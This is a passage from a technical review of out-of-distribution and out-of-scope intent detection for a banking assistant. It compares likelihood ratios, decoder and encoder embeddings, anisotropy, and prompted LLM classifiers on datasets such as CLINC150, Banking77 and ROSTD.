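| Ratio, square-root noise | 96.4% (20.1%) | 92.7% (35.2%) |
| Generative classifier, plain likelihood | 97.4% (10.9%) | 85.2% (44.6%) |
| Generative classifier, ratio, frequency noise | 97.9% (10.6%) | 95.8% (18.5%) |
| Generative classifier, ratio, square-root noise | 98.2% (7.4%) | 94.2% (22.2%) |

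In Gangal and colleagues' results on ROSTD, the ratio did not always beat plain likelihood, although they write that it always does. Without labels, the ratio had a lower AUROC than plain likelihood with two of the three kinds of noise, and a higher false alarm rate with all three. On SNIPS, the ratio helped with every kind of noise.

The difference probably comes from the OOD texts. ROSTD's OOD sentences seem to be mostly far-OOD, so their words are already improbable under the ID model and a likelihood ratio has little to correct. The held-out SNIPS intents share much more of their phrasing with the known ones. The best kind of noise also differed between the two datasets, so a developer would need some OOD examples to choose it, or would risk choosing poorly.

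### A large model and its own pretrained version

A large pretrained model can serve as the background model without any noised text. It was trained on almost every kind of text, so it represents fluent text in general better than a model trained on scrambled requests does. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 (7 and 13 billion parameters) and Mistral 7B to predict the next token of the ID texts, using LoRA and no labels. The OOD score is the pretrained model's log-likelihood minus the fine-tuned model's.

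With 20 Newsgroups as the in-distribution data, the likelihood ratio from the smaller Llama model had a rounded AUROC of 100.0% against each of SST-2, MNLI, RTE, IMDB, image captions and news headlines. Plain likelihood had an AUROC of 75.5% against IMDB and between 0.2% and 6.3% against the other five, whose texts are much shorter than newsgroup posts. Reversing the sign of the likelihood score would have raised those five AUROCs to between 93.7% and 99.8%, but only by detecting short texts.

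The log ratio is also a sum over tokens, so it can be much larger for a long post than for a short snippet, and length may have helped the ratio here. Length can't explain its result on the IMDB reviews, which are similarly long. RoBERTa without fine-tuning, at about a sixtieth of the size, had already solved most of these pairs.

The intent datasets are more informative. Zhang and colleagues also reran three earlier methods on the same splits. The table gives AUROCs and includes two of those methods. Its first two columns show results for the 7-billion-parameter Llama model.

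| Dataset | Plain likelihood | Ratio | Gangal and colleagues' method | Podolskiy and colleagues' method, with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROSTD | 96.0% | 99.4% | 98.1% | 99.8% |
| SNIPS | 91.2% | 99.3% | 95.5% | 97.8% |
| CLINC150 | 82.1% | 91.7% | 88.3% | 98.2% |

The ratio beat plain likelihood on all three datasets. The paper's formula for plain likelihood uses the pretrained model's parameters, which would mean the baseline model was not trained on the ID texts. Its AUROC of 96.0% on ROSTD would be surprisingly high for such a model, so the experiments may have used the fine-tuned one.

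The strong result on SNIPS comes from a single split, in which requests about weather and restaurants were out-of-distribution. These are probably easier to recognise than the closely related intents that made other splits difficult. On CLINC150, the ratio was only 3.4 points better than the method based on small LSTMs, and the 13-billion-parameter model was no better than the smaller one. The Mahalanobis method with labels was clearly better, with an error rate of 9.2% at the 95% threshold, compared with 38.4% for the ratio.

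Zhang and colleagues suggest that labels help more on CLINC150 because it has 150 classes. It also likely matters that its foreign and ID queries share a style. Fine-tuning on CLINC150 makes text phrased as a request to an assistant more probable, including unsupported requests. Tuning would raise the likelihood of the bank's balance question in the same way, so a bank that has labelled requests should prefer a distance score from a fine-tuned encoder. The encoder also needs much less compute, since the ratio requires two runs of a model with billions of parameters.

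Model size seems to matter up to a point. Zhang and colleagues report that Jin and colleagues tried the same ratio with GPT-2 in 2022 and found it worse than their own contrastive method. With Llama, the ratio scored 91.7% on CLINC150, slightly above that method's 90.2%.

### Spam, and the choice of background

Spam is an example of out-of-distribution text that does not resemble the ordinary language captured by the background model. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 only on legitimate messages and used the likelihood ratio between the fine-tuned and background models to detect spam.

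| Spam dataset | Plain likelihood | Ratio | Ratio, with a background model tuned on spam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text messages | 96.0% | 86.6% | 100.0% |
| SpamAssassin emails | 96.4% | 96.0% | 99.8% |
| Enron emails | 72.1% | 99.1% | 99.9% |
| LingSpam emails | 55.2% | 96.7% | 99.8% |

Plain likelihood beat the likelihood ratio by almost 10 points on text messages. Spammers often misspell words on purpose to get past filters, and both models assign the misspellings low probability, so the ratio cancels the most useful evidence. Tuning the background model on spam solved the problem, as expected from the Neyman-Pearson argument. But this makes the detector a supervised spam filter, which may not recognise a new kind of spam.

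A bank could similarly train the background model on logged requests that its staff have marked as unsupported. With only a few dozen of them, the model might learn little beyond those particular requests.

### A background model that knows too much

The derivation assumes that the background model is worse than the tuned model at predicting the semantic part. If the pretrained model was trained on many banking conversations, it might give the transfer request a log-likelihood of −41 instead of −60. The log ratio then falls from +20 to +1, which is so close to the foreign text's −1 that ordinary variation between messages could easily reverse their order. Tuning on too few examples has much the same effect, because the tuned model barely differs from the original. Adding too little noise does too, since without any noise the two models learn the same distribution and the log ratio is close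 to zero for every text.

A background model can also be too weak. If it gives each of the $V$ tokens in the vocabulary the same probability, then $\log p_0(x) = -T \log V$. The ratio then ranks texts of equal length exactly as plain likelihood does, so common phrases distort the ranking again.

Developers can check for the first problem by computing the log ratio per token on held-out ID texts. An average near zero means the background model predicts the domain about as well as the tuned one. The texts must be held out because the tuned model may have memorised its training examples, which would inflate the average. Dividing by the number of tokens lets developers use one threshold for long and short requests, although a three-word request still provides little evidence.

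Another method, which needs no second model, compares the loss at each position with the entropy of the predicted distribution. This entropy is the average of $-\log p$ over all possible next tokens, weighted by their predicted probabilities. A high loss is less suspicious where the model predicts a person's name than in the middle of a stock phrase, because many names are possible. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* uses an entropy correction of this kind to find pretraining texts. The same correction could plausibly help detect out-of-distribution texts, but success at finding memorised texts would not establish that.

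### Models that generate text

A model that writes summaries or translations has two likelihoods, one for the input and one for the output given the input, and one can be high when the other is low. A summariser trained on news might turn a chat log into a fluent, news-like summary, but the summary's low perplexity would not show that the chat log resembled the training data. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models* adds that these models may degrade more than classifiers on out-of-distribution inputs, because they make a long series of predictions that depend on one another. Its detector uses embeddings of the input and output, and the system withholds outputs that are likely to be poor.

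Zhang and colleagues tested the likelihood ratio on question-answering models and found that the best part of the exchange to score depends on the model. One test used MetaMath, a version of Llama 2 fine-tuned for mathematics, with school maths problems as ID data and general yes-or-no questions as OOD data. The ratio for the question had an AUROC of 5.4%, while the ratio for the model's answer, given the question, had 71.6%. Another test used a model tuned on legal text, with general reading questions as OOD data. The ratio for the answer given the question had an AUROC of 39.2%, while the ratio for the answer alone had 90.8%.

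Zhang and colleagues attribute the poor results for questions to how short and uninformative the questions are. The tuning may also be responsible, since training a model to give good answers doesn't necessarily teach it which questions are typical. A bank that wants to score its customers' messages should therefore tune a model on those messages.

### When token probabilities are unavailable

All of these scores require the probability of every token in the customer's message. *Simplex-Optimized Hybrid Ensemble for Large Language Model Text Detection* (2025), a paper on detecting machine-written text, notes that proprietary models often don't provide token probabilities. An interface that reports them only for tokens the model generates is also insufficient, because the customer wrote the text to be scored. The ratio requires these probabilities from both the tuned model and the background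 model.

The language model that scores a message can be different from the model that classifies it. A bank that uses a closed model for its assistant can download an open one, tune it on past customer messages, and compute the ratio on its own computers. The score measures how unusual a message is compared with those past messages. It doesn't directly show whether the closed model will handle the message correctly.

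## Embeddings from decoder-only models compared with fine-tuned encoders

A decoder-only model computes a vector for each token, called a hidden state, before it computes next-token probabilities. A detector can use one of these vectors as the embedding of a text and ignore the probabilities. The detector can then use distance scores again, which raises the question of whether a model with billions of parameters produces better embeddings than RoBERTa.

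### Writing the label instead of choosing a class

Liu and colleagues put each text into a short template that ends with a heading for the output, and they use the last token's vector as the embedding. At that position, the model is about to write its answer. They then tune it to write the name of the class. For a text $x$ and a class name with tokens $a_1, \dots, a_L$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{gen}} = -\sum_{i=1}^{L} \log p(a_i \mid x, a_1, \dots, a_{i-1})$$

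Only the tokens of the class name count towards the loss, so the model learns to predict the label that follows the customer's message. In the tuning for likelihood ratios, a model learned to predict the message itself.

When the model has no classification layer, Liu and colleagues compute MSP and energy from the probability and logit of the first token of each class name. They rename a class if its name starts with the same token as another's (for example, "position" becomes "location").

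They tune with LoRA, which adds a small learned correction to a weight matrix $W$:

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r} BA$$

In the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, $W$ is a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix with 16.8 million entries. With rank $r = 16$, $B$ has 16 columns and $A$ has 16 rows, so together they have 131,072 entries. Liu and colleagues correct four such matrices in each of the model's 32 layers, so the number of trained entries equals about 0.25% of the model's parameter count.

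### LLaMA without tuning

Liu and colleagues tested LLaMA with 7, 13, 30 and 65 billion parameters. For the far-OOD tests, they used SST-2 or 20 Newsgroups as ID data and datasets for other tasks as OOD data. For the near-OOD tests, they used half of the banking or travel intents in CLINC150 as ID data and the other half as OOD data. The table gives AUROC, with FPR95 in brackets.

| ID data | Parameters | Mahalanobis | Cosine | MSP | Energy |
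|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 7 billion | 99.1% (0.0%) | 99.0% (0.6%) | 90.5% (31.8%) | 36.8% (93.0%) |
| SST-2 | 65 billion | 99.1% (0.7%) | 99.0% (0.7%) | 77.6% (62.1%) | 54.4% (82.1%) |
| 20 Newsgroups | 7 billion | 99.7% (0.0%) | 99.8% (0.0%) | 44.1% (92.9%) | 57.1% (78.4%) |
| 20 Newsgroups | 65 billion | 100.0% (0.0%) | 99.9% (0.0%) | 61.6% (76.4%) | 50.8% (92.5%) |
| Banking intents | 7 billion | 89.6% (56.8%) | 89.1% (58.7%) | 72.0% (81.4%) | 72.2% (81.8%) |
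| Banking intents | 13 billion | 90.5% (40.8%) | 90.3% (51.4%) | 73.9% (76.9%) | 71.3% (83.1%) |
| Banking intents | 30 billion | 89.5% (47.2%) | 91.0% (42.4%) | 73.3% (81.3%) | 72.4% (79.5%) |
| Banking intents | 65 billion | 95.1% (25.5%) | 95.6% (20.0%) | 82.3% (60.4%) | 82.6% (61.4%) |
| Travel intents | 7 billion | 89.5% (68.0%) | 88.7% (73.8%) | 58.4% (92.1%) | 63.7% (91.2%) |
| Travel intents | 65 billion | 95.9% (18.2%) | 97.6% (7.6%) | 73.9% (74.5%) | 75.5% (68.1%) |

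Every size of LLaMA had an AUROC of at least 99% on far-OOD text with either distance score. MSP and energy were much worse, and energy was often no better than chance on far-OOD text. Before tuning, the model hasn't been trained to answer with a class name, so the probabilities of those names carry little information.

Held-out intents were much harder to detect. With the Mahalanobis score, the smallest model accepted 56.8% of unsupported banking requests. Liu and colleagues conclude that near-OOD detection improves with scale, but on banking almost all of the improvement came between 30 and 65 billion parameters. Half of the banking domain's test set is only 210 or 240 queries, so the differences among the three smaller models may be due to chance, though the gap between them and the largest model probably isn't.

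The Mahalanobis score did surprisingly well given how little data it was fitted on. Liu and colleagues used the validation set, which has at most 160 queries for the known banking intents. The embeddings of those queries span at most 4% of the smallest model's 4,096 dimensions. Shrinking the covariance estimate might help, but they didn't try it.

### LLaMA after tuning

Liu and colleagues tuned the 7-billion-parameter model on 1, 5 or 10 examples per class, or on all the training data. The table shows some of their results, averaged over five seeds.

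| ID data | Examples per class | ID accuracy | Mahalanobis | Cosine | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking intents | 1 | 58.9% | 50.0% (100%) | 90.5% (51.0%) | 87.0% (65.8%) |
| Banking intents | 5 | 88.2% | 86.3% (61.4%) | 96.2% (25.5%) | 90.3% (46.3%) |
| Banking intents | 10 | 94.9% | 93.7% (42.4%) | 96.8% (15.7%) | 91.9% (34.6%) |
| Banking intents | All | 97.3% | 95.8% (23.1%) | 96.4% (14.7%) | 93.0% (22.5%) |
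| SST-2 | 1 | 53.5% | 50.0% (100%) | 95.4% (25.0%) | 71.6% (58.9%) |
| SST-2 | 10 | 85.7% | 96.7% (20.4%) | 99.1% (0.9%) | 89.6% (37.9%) |
| SST-2 | All | 97.6% | 99.3% (0.4%) | 99.3% (0.5%) | 96.1% (18.9%) |

Tuning the smallest model lowered FPR95 on held-out banking intents more than switching to an untuned model nine times its size. With the cosine score, tuning reduced FPR95 from 58.7% to 14.7%, compared with 20.0% for the untuned 65-billion-parameter model. On travel intents, tuning reduced it to 4.9%. Ten examples per intent were nearly as good as the full training set, which would suit a bank just starting to label its messages.

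The Mahalanobis score's AUROC of 50% with one example per class is an artefact of how the score was fitted. Liu and colleagues also cut the validation set to one example per class, so each class mean was the embedding of a single text and the covariance was zero. With a pseudo-inverse, every text then scores 0. The cosine score doesn't need a covariance estimate, which explains much of its advantage when data is scarce. With all the data, the two scores had almost the same AUROC.

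The smaller validation set also makes the rows harder to compare, because it leaves fewer texts for the cosine method to use. On SST-2, cosine scored 99.0% with the full validation set before tuning, but 95.4% with the smaller set after tuning on one example per class. The drop could come from the tuning, the smaller set or both.

Liu and colleagues also fine-tuned LLaMA the usual way, replacing the part that predicts tokens with a new classification layer. On SST-2, all the detectors, especially the distance scores, did better when the model was trained to generate the label instead. In plots of the embeddings, the classes separated into clusters during this generative training but stayed apart from the OOD texts.

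A possible reason is that the model already has an output vector for each word in a class name, so tuning starts from pretrained weights. A new classification layer starts from random weights, which can disturb the rest of the model, as probably happened with RoBERTa. Liu and colleagues don't test this explanation. They also compare the two kinds of tuning only on SST-2 with far-OOD text, so it isn't clear that the result would help a bank detect unsupported requests.

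### The same tests with RoBERTa

Liu and colleagues compared LLaMA with RoBERTa Large on far-OOD text. They ran the untuned RoBERTa themselves and took the fine-tuned results from Zhou and colleagues. The table shows FPR95.

| ID data | Score | RoBERTa Large, untuned | LLaMA 7B, untuned | RoBERTa Large, tuned | LLaMA 7B, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | Mahalanobis | 15.2% | 0.0% | 18.3% | 0.4% |
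| SST-2 | Cosine | 41.4% | 0.6% | 23.6% | 0.5% |
| 20 Newsgroups | Mahalanobis | 0.2% | 0.0% | 7.3% | 0.3% |
| 20 Newsgroups | Cosine | 0.2% | 0.0% | 10.7% | 0.7% |

LLaMA clearly outperforms RoBERTa after tuning, but the RoBERTa in this table was tuned with plain cross-entropy. With the margin loss, Zhou and colleagues had already brought RoBERTa Large down to 0.6% on SST-2, about the same as LLaMA. On 20 Newsgroups, an untuned copy of RoBERTa is sufficient. LLaMA's advantage is that one tuned model handled both far-OOD text and held-out intents reasonably well, while an encoder may need a second, untuned copy.

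On held-out banking intents, the reported gap is much larger.

| Model, tuned on all the data | Mahalanobis | Cosine | MSP | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa Large | 82.1% | 79.3% | 67.0% | 71.7% |
| LLaMA 7B | 95.8% | 96.4% | 93.6% | 93.0% |

These AUROCs are the best evidence for the larger model. They reflect errors such as RoBERTa accepting most questions about the balance of a bill when questions about a bank balance were ID. LLaMA usually rejected the bill questions, though it did accept "what is the balance on my bills".

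Still, the RoBERTa figures look low. Cho and colleagues got 90.1% on held-out intents from Banking77 with a fully fine-tuned GPT-2 Small, which is less than half the size of RoBERTa Large. The datasets differ, but it would be odd for a good encoder to do so much worse on similar requests. Liu and colleagues don't report RoBERTa's accuracy or training settings for this test. Large encoders sometimes fail to train on small datasets, and a failed run or two would pull the average down.

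Even if the gap is real, it can't be attributed to the decoder design, because LLaMA has about 19 times as many parameters as RoBERTa Large and was trained on far more text. The fine-tuning also differed, since LLaMA was tuned with LoRA and labels written as text.

### Whether LLaMA's embeddings spread out evenly

Liu and colleagues explain both the success of cosine distance and RoBERTa's errors by the shape of the embedding space. Embeddings are isotropic if they spread evenly over all directions and anisotropic if they crowd into a few, for example into a narrow cone. They measured this by the average cosine between the embeddings $h_i$ of $n$ texts:

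$$\text{anisotropy} = \frac{1}{n^2 - n}\left|\sum_i \sum_{j \neq i} \cos(h_i, h_j)\right|$$

On the banking queries, the average cosine similarity between embeddings was 0.553 for LLaMA 7B and 0.999 for RoBERTa Large. These correspond to angles of about 56° and 2°, so RoBERTa's embeddings lay in a much narrower cone.

*Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers* (2024) argues that a cosine should be judged against what isotropic vectors of the same dimension would give. In 4,096 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions averages 0 with a standard deviation of only 0.016, so 0.553 is still very high, and both models are strongly anisotropic.

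The average cosine can also miss crowding. If half the embeddings are at (1, 0) and half at (−1, 0), the average cosine is about zero even though all the embeddings lie on one line. *A Cluster-based Approach for Improving Isotropy in Contextual Embedding Space* (2021) describes such a case in GPT-2, and *The Geometry of Low-Resource Language Representations* (2026) therefore separately measures how evenly the variance is spread across dimensions. Liu and colleagues report no such measure.

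A narrow cone doesn't have to hurt cosine distance either. Suppose every embedding has the same large first coordinate $c$, followed by smaller coordinates $v$ or $w$ that depend on the text. Then

$$1 - \cos \approx \frac{\lVert v - w \rVert^2}{2c^2}$$

All the cosines are close to 1, but they still rank pairs of texts by the ordinary distance between $v$ and $w$. This fits the newsgroup results, where untuned RoBERTa's cosine score had an FPR95 of 0.2%.

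The damage comes from coordinates that are both large and variable. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, found that between one and five "rogue dimensions" dominate the cosine similarities between tokens in BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and XLNet. In RoBERTa's last layer, two of the 768 dimensions accounted for about 92% of the average cosine similarity. With three dimensions removed, the new similarities explained only 30% of the variance in the original ones. They correct for this by standardising each dimension, subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation.

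Anisotropy is unlikely to explain RoBERTa's errors on banking requests. The Mahalanobis score already corrects for it, yet RoBERTa still scored 13.7 points lower than LLaMA with that method. Liu and colleagues also describe anisotropy as a property of models before tuning, while the banking errors come from a tuned RoBERTa. Podolskiy and colleagues found that fine-tuning on intents made RoBERTa's class means nearly perpendicular to one another, so it had presumably removed the anisotropy.

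Decoder-only models do not typically produce evenly spread embeddings. Timkey and van Schijndel measured an average cosine similarity in the last layer of 0.885 for GPT-2 and 0.745 for RoBERTa. *Low Anisotropy Sense Retrofitting (LASeR)* (2021) also found GPT-2 more anisotropic than BERT and ELECTRA.

Newer and larger decoders can also have crowded embeddings, with much of the variance in one dimension. In *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, Parupudi (2026) measured the share of variance in the single most variable dimension for 19 models. RoBERTa and all five untuned decoders, including Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B, fell in the crowded group. On the crowded models, comparing the rank order of the coordinates matched labelled sentence similarity better than cosine did, by an average of 0.053 in rank correlation. On well-spread models, no alternative was noticeably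 better than cosine. These tests cover sentence similarity, not OOD detection, but a rank-based distance would be easy to try on LLaMA's embeddings.

Some later work builds on the isotropy claim, including *Diversity-grounded Channel Prototypical Learning for Out-of-Distribution Intent Detection* (2024), which classifies intents by cosine matching. Cosine can be a good score for LLaMA even if the claim is false. It doesn't require a covariance matrix, which is reason enough to use it when the embeddings have thousands of dimensions and there are only a few dozen examples.

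### Text-embedding models built from decoders

A text-embedding model learns to give similar vectors to texts with similar meanings, usually through a contrastive loss on pairs of texts. Developers increasingly build such models from decoder-only models. One method, LLM2Vec, lets each token attend to the whole text, trains the model to predict masked tokens, and then adds contrastive training.

In *Text-ADBench*, Xiao and Fan (2025) tested LLM2Vec versions of three decoders on twelve datasets. They treated one or more classes as ID, usually without using their class labels, and other classes as OOD. The table gives AUROCs averaged over ten detectors. In the newsgroup column, the OOD data are for-sale posts. The spam column uses text messages.

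| Embedding | Token used | All 12 datasets | Newsgroups | Spam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | Average | 66.1% | 56.3% | 40.3% |
| BERT Large | Average | 67.7% | 54.9% | 51.8% |
| LLaMA 2 7B, masked prediction only | Last | 60.7% | 47.4% | 62.2% |
| LLaMA 2 7B, with supervised contrastive training | Last | 80.8% | 57.5% | 91.4% |
| LLaMA 3 8B, with supervised contrastive training | Average | 80.8% | 60.1% | 86.6% |
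| Mistral 7B, with supervised contrastive training | Last | 79.3% | 53.1% | 83.7% |
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-large | – | 77.7% | 51.8% | 65.4% |

Contrastive training raised LLaMA 2's score by 20 points, from below BERT to well above it. LLaMA 3 and Mistral started higher, at about 76%. Xiao and Fan conclude that embeddings from large models are better for this task, but they didn't use contrastive training on BERT, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain comes from size. The last token's embedding usually worked better than an average over tokens. Neural detectors had no clear advantage over nearest neighbours.

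Even good general-purpose embeddings miss differences that a classifier would learn. With positive IMDB film reviews as ID and negative ones as OOD, no embedding averaged above 57%. For-sale posts were also hard to separate from the other 19 newsgroups, and the best embedding averaged 72.0%. Zhou and colleagues' fine-tuned RoBERTa reached 76% to 79% on held-out newsgroups, though the groups were chosen at random.

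*TAD-Bench* (Cao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) included a small model with contrastive training, the 22-million-parameter MiniLM. On spam emails, its best AUROC was 96.3%, against 96.4% for OpenAI's largest embedding model and 91.5% for the one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2. MiniLM was less consistent on harder material such as political fact-checks. On hate speech and offensive language, AUROCs rarely passed 60% for any of the embeddings.

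Nearest-neighbour scores did badly on spam text messages, with an AUROC of 36.6% for Llama 3.2 and 21.1% for Qwen2.5, far below chance. Cao and colleagues left the spam in the data used for fitting, and spam messages resemble one another, so each one had close neighbours and looked familiar. A bank that fits a detector on raw logs could have the same problem if many customers ask for the same unsupported service.

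Here too, a score with an acceptable AUROC can be useless at a given threshold. The nearest-neighbour scores that Ganguly and colleagues tested on toxic text had AUROCs of 80% or more, but their error rate at the 95% threshold typically exceeded 80%.

### What the larger model costs

LLaMA 7B needs roughly 19 times as much computation per token as RoBERTa Large. Liu and colleagues ran it on one 80 GB GPU and the 65B model on four. Storing the weights at lower precision saves memory. With SST-2 as ID data, 16-bit weights barely changed the 7B model's cosine AUROC (98.7% against 99.0%), but 8-bit weights lowered it to 96.0%. Liu and colleagues didn't test lower precision on held-out intents, where a drop in AUROC would matter more.

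For far-OOD text, a 7B decoder isn't worth the extra compute, because RoBERTa can do almost as well, either without fine-tuning or with the right kind. The decoder might be worth it for detecting unsupported requests from the same domain, but the only evidence is one comparison with a suspiciously weak encoder. On the full CLINC150 dataset, a fine-tuned RoBERTa did better than the 7B model that Zhang and colleagues used for likelihood ratios. A bank should therefore fine-tune an encoder first and, if it accepts too many held-out unsupported requests, try a 7B decoder on the same requests.

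If the bank's assistant already runs on an open decoder, getting the hidden state for each answer takes almost no extra computation. *Intent Detection in the Age of LLMs* (2024) describes a two-step system of this kind, in which the model first picks a supported intent and the system then uses the last token's vector to decide whether the request is out-of-scope.

Most of this evidence comes from models that are several generations old. Besides the first LLaMA, Liu and colleagues tested OPT 6.7B and LLaMA 2 7B, and LLaMA 2 was slightly better than its predecessor (97.0% against 96.4% with cosine on banking intents). The newest models in the anomaly benchmarks are LLaMA 3, Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5. Barkley and colleagues and Ganguly and colleagues used models from the Qwen3 family. None of these studies tests a decoder with more than 65 billion parameters or one released in 2026, and the BERT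 and RoBERTa encoders used for comparison date from 2018 and 2019. Closed models don't expose their hidden states, so outsiders can test only the embeddings that the developers sell. None of the studies compares a recent decoder with a carefully tuned encoder on the same held-out intents.

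## Prompting a language model to say whether a text is in scope

A developer can also use a large language model as a detector without touching its embeddings or likelihoods. The prompt lists the supported intents, adds an "out of scope" option and asks which one fits the message. This needs no training, and it works with closed models that return only text. A prompt for a bank with five supported actions might look like this:

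> Which action is the customer asking for? Reply with one label.
>
> - transfer_money: send money to someone or move it between accounts
> - pay_bill: pay a company's bill
> - report_fraud: report a payment the customer did not make
> - replace_card: order a new card
> - change_pin: change a card's PIN
> - out_of_scope: none of these actions
>
> Message: how much is my electric bill?

This is a zero-shot prompt. A few-shot prompt adds example messages under each label. Either kind can include a request for the model's confidence, for example as a number from 0 to 100.

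The correct reply is out_of_scope, because the customer wants to know an amount and none of the five actions looks one up. But the message mentions a bill, so pay_bill fits far better than the other four actions. If the model picks the action that fits best, the assistant will offer to make a payment.

Models showed this tendency on exam questions too. In *LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option* (2024), "None of the above" replaced the correct answer, and only GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini ever chose it more than 48.5% of the time. *LLMs' Classification Performance is Overclaimed* (2024) reports that GPT-4 and Claude 3 tended to pick a wrong intent from Banking77 when the right one was missing from the list.

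### Models of 2023 and 2024

In *Beyond the Known*, Wang, He and colleagues (2024) gave ChatGPT (the GPT-3.5 version of March 2023) a zero-shot prompt that listed some of the intents in Banking77 or CLINC150. Messages with the remaining intents counted as out of scope. The table compares ChatGPT's ID accuracy and out-of-scope recall with those of UniNL, an encoder fine-tuned with a nearest-neighbour contrastive loss.

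| Dataset | Intents listed | ChatGPT, ID accuracy | ChatGPT, recall | UniNL, ID accuracy | UniNL, recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking77 | 25% (about 19) | 73.2% | 39.1% | 78.6% | 93.0% |
| Banking77 | 50% (about 38) | 71.3% | 22.2% | 84.7% | 78.2% |
| Banking77 | 75% (about 58) | 62.9% | 15.6% | 81.8% | 85.7% |
| CLINC150 | 25% (about 38) | 81.3% | 58.2% | 97.3% | 77.3% |
| CLINC150 | 50% (75) | 82.4% | 37.3% | 95.8% | 80.0% |
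| CLINC150 | 75% (about 113) | 74.8% | 33.2% | 93.8% | 84.0% |

ChatGPT's accuracy on supported requests was respectable for a model without training examples, but it accepted most of the unsupported banking requests. With 20 intents listed, GPT-4 labelled 87.5% of supported requests correctly, against 74.8% for ChatGPT, but it was hardly better at detecting unsupported requests, with a recall of 49.5% against 48.5%. Wang and colleagues don't report cost or delay.

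*Intent Detection in the Age of LLMs* gave models a description of each intent and the training messages most similar to the new one, and had them reason before answering. It tested seven Claude and Mistral models on six datasets of real messages, with 8 to 59 intents each. The baseline was SetFit, a fine-tuned sentence encoder, with artificial outliers added to its training data. Average recall was 64.1% for Mistral Large, 60.1% for Claude 3 Haiku and 48.9% for SetFit. Haiku typically took 1.7 seconds per message, and SetFit took 0.03 seconds.

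The results behind these averages vary widely. Haiku caught 96.1% of out-of-scope messages on a shopping dataset with 8 intents and 3.6% on another with 13, so its average is little help in predicting how well it would work for a particular bank.

### Models of 2025 and 2026

Newer models can do much better. *When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned NLU?* (Rodrigues and Vas, 2026) compares a fine-tuned RoBERTa with Claude Haiku 4.5, given all 150 CLINC150 intents in a zero-shot prompt.

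| Model | ID accuracy | Out-of-scope recall | Median delay | Cost per 1,000 requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 89.2% | 85.6% | 981 ms | $0.25 |
| RoBERTa | 96.0% | 58.1% | 2.4 ms | none beyond running it |

Rodrigues and Vas conclude that the language model is the better choice when out-of-scope detection is critical. However, they trained RoBERTa to predict out-of-scope as an extra class, which is a weak way to use an encoder. With the Mahalanobis score, Podolskiy and colleagues' RoBERTa caught 92.7% of out-of-scope queries while rejecting 5% of supported ones. Haiku's recall and F1 imply that it rejected about 3.5% of supported queries. The rejection rates differ slightly, but the comparison gives no reason to think Haiku is the better detector on this dataset.

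Haiku has a clearer advantage when the list of intents changes. Rodrigues and Vas split CLINC150 into two imaginary apps with 75 intents each. RoBERTa trained on the first app scored 96.8% there and 0% on the second, because its classification layer had no outputs for the new labels. Haiku scored about 94% on both when given each app's list of intents.

A test on contact-centre data shows how much current models differ. *Can Decision Models Replace LLMs in Real-World Contact Center Classification* (Laskar, Fu and TN, 2026) used 762 synthetic customer messages, 144 of which matched no listed intent. Each prompt offered between 4 and 21 options. The test covered ordinary language models and "decision models", which return a probability for each option instead of writing text. The table shows some models of each kind, with the decision models in the last two rows. The costs are for classification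 requests in general.

| Model | ID accuracy | Out-of-scope recall | Cost per 1,000 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 86.4% | 84.7% | $1.73 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 86.4% | 81.3% | own hardware, 1.6 s per request |
| GPT-6 Luna | 87.5% | 56.9% | $0.29 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 89.8% | 41.7% | $0.58 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 90.5% | 29.2% | $0.34 |
| Gemini-Decision-1 | 83.3% | 86.8% | $0.20 |
| JEV 1.13 | 92.1% | 21.5% | $0.09 |

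Among these models, those with higher accuracy on supported requests have lower recall. A model that rarely answers "no intent" rejects few supported requests, so part of the difference is probably due to how readily the models reject requests rather than how well they distinguish supported requests from unsupported ones.

Claude Haiku 5.5 caught 29.2% of out-of-scope messages when given at most 21 options, while the older Haiku 4.5 caught 85.6% when given the 150 intents in CLINC150. The prompts and messages differed, and Haiku 4.5 may have seen CLINC150 in training. A good result on CLINC150 evidently doesn't guarantee a good one on a company's own intents.

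Neither study tests the largest current models as intent classifiers. Laskar and colleagues use GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 only as reference judges for other tasks. Neither study compares a current model with an encoder that uses a distance score on the same held-out intents.

### Long lists, broad intents and wording

Wang and colleagues measured the effect of list length by varying the number of banking intents listed and keeping 20 others as out-of-scope. Given no examples, ChatGPT's recall fell from 72.6% with five intents listed to 31.9% with 40, where it had more labels it could wrongly match to a text.

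With 40 intents, adding one example per intent raised recall to 45.6%, but with five examples it fell to 32.8%, even though accuracy on supported requests kept rising, to 86.8%. With only five intents, five examples per intent raised recall to 88.9%, close to UniNL's 90.9%.

Broad intents can also make out-of-scope text harder to detect. *Intent Detection in the Age of LLMs* describes a controlled experiment with 20 narrow shopping intents, such as asking for a laptop within a budget or with a good returns policy. Merging several into one broad intent made out-of-scope detection worse, and more so for the language models than for SetFit. A bank that replaced "pay_bill" with "bills" would have the same problem, because a question about the amount owed arguably belongs under "bills". The description should therefore state what the intent excludes as well as what it includes.

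Small changes to the prompt can have large effects. Wang and colleagues tried five versions of a prompt on Llama 2 70B, and recall ranged from 28.4% to 49.5%. Changing the order of the parts lowered recall from 49.5% to 33.4%, and asking for a reason before the answer lowered it to 42.0%. None of the studies of newer models described here repeated this experiment, so it is unclear how sensitive those models are to such changes.

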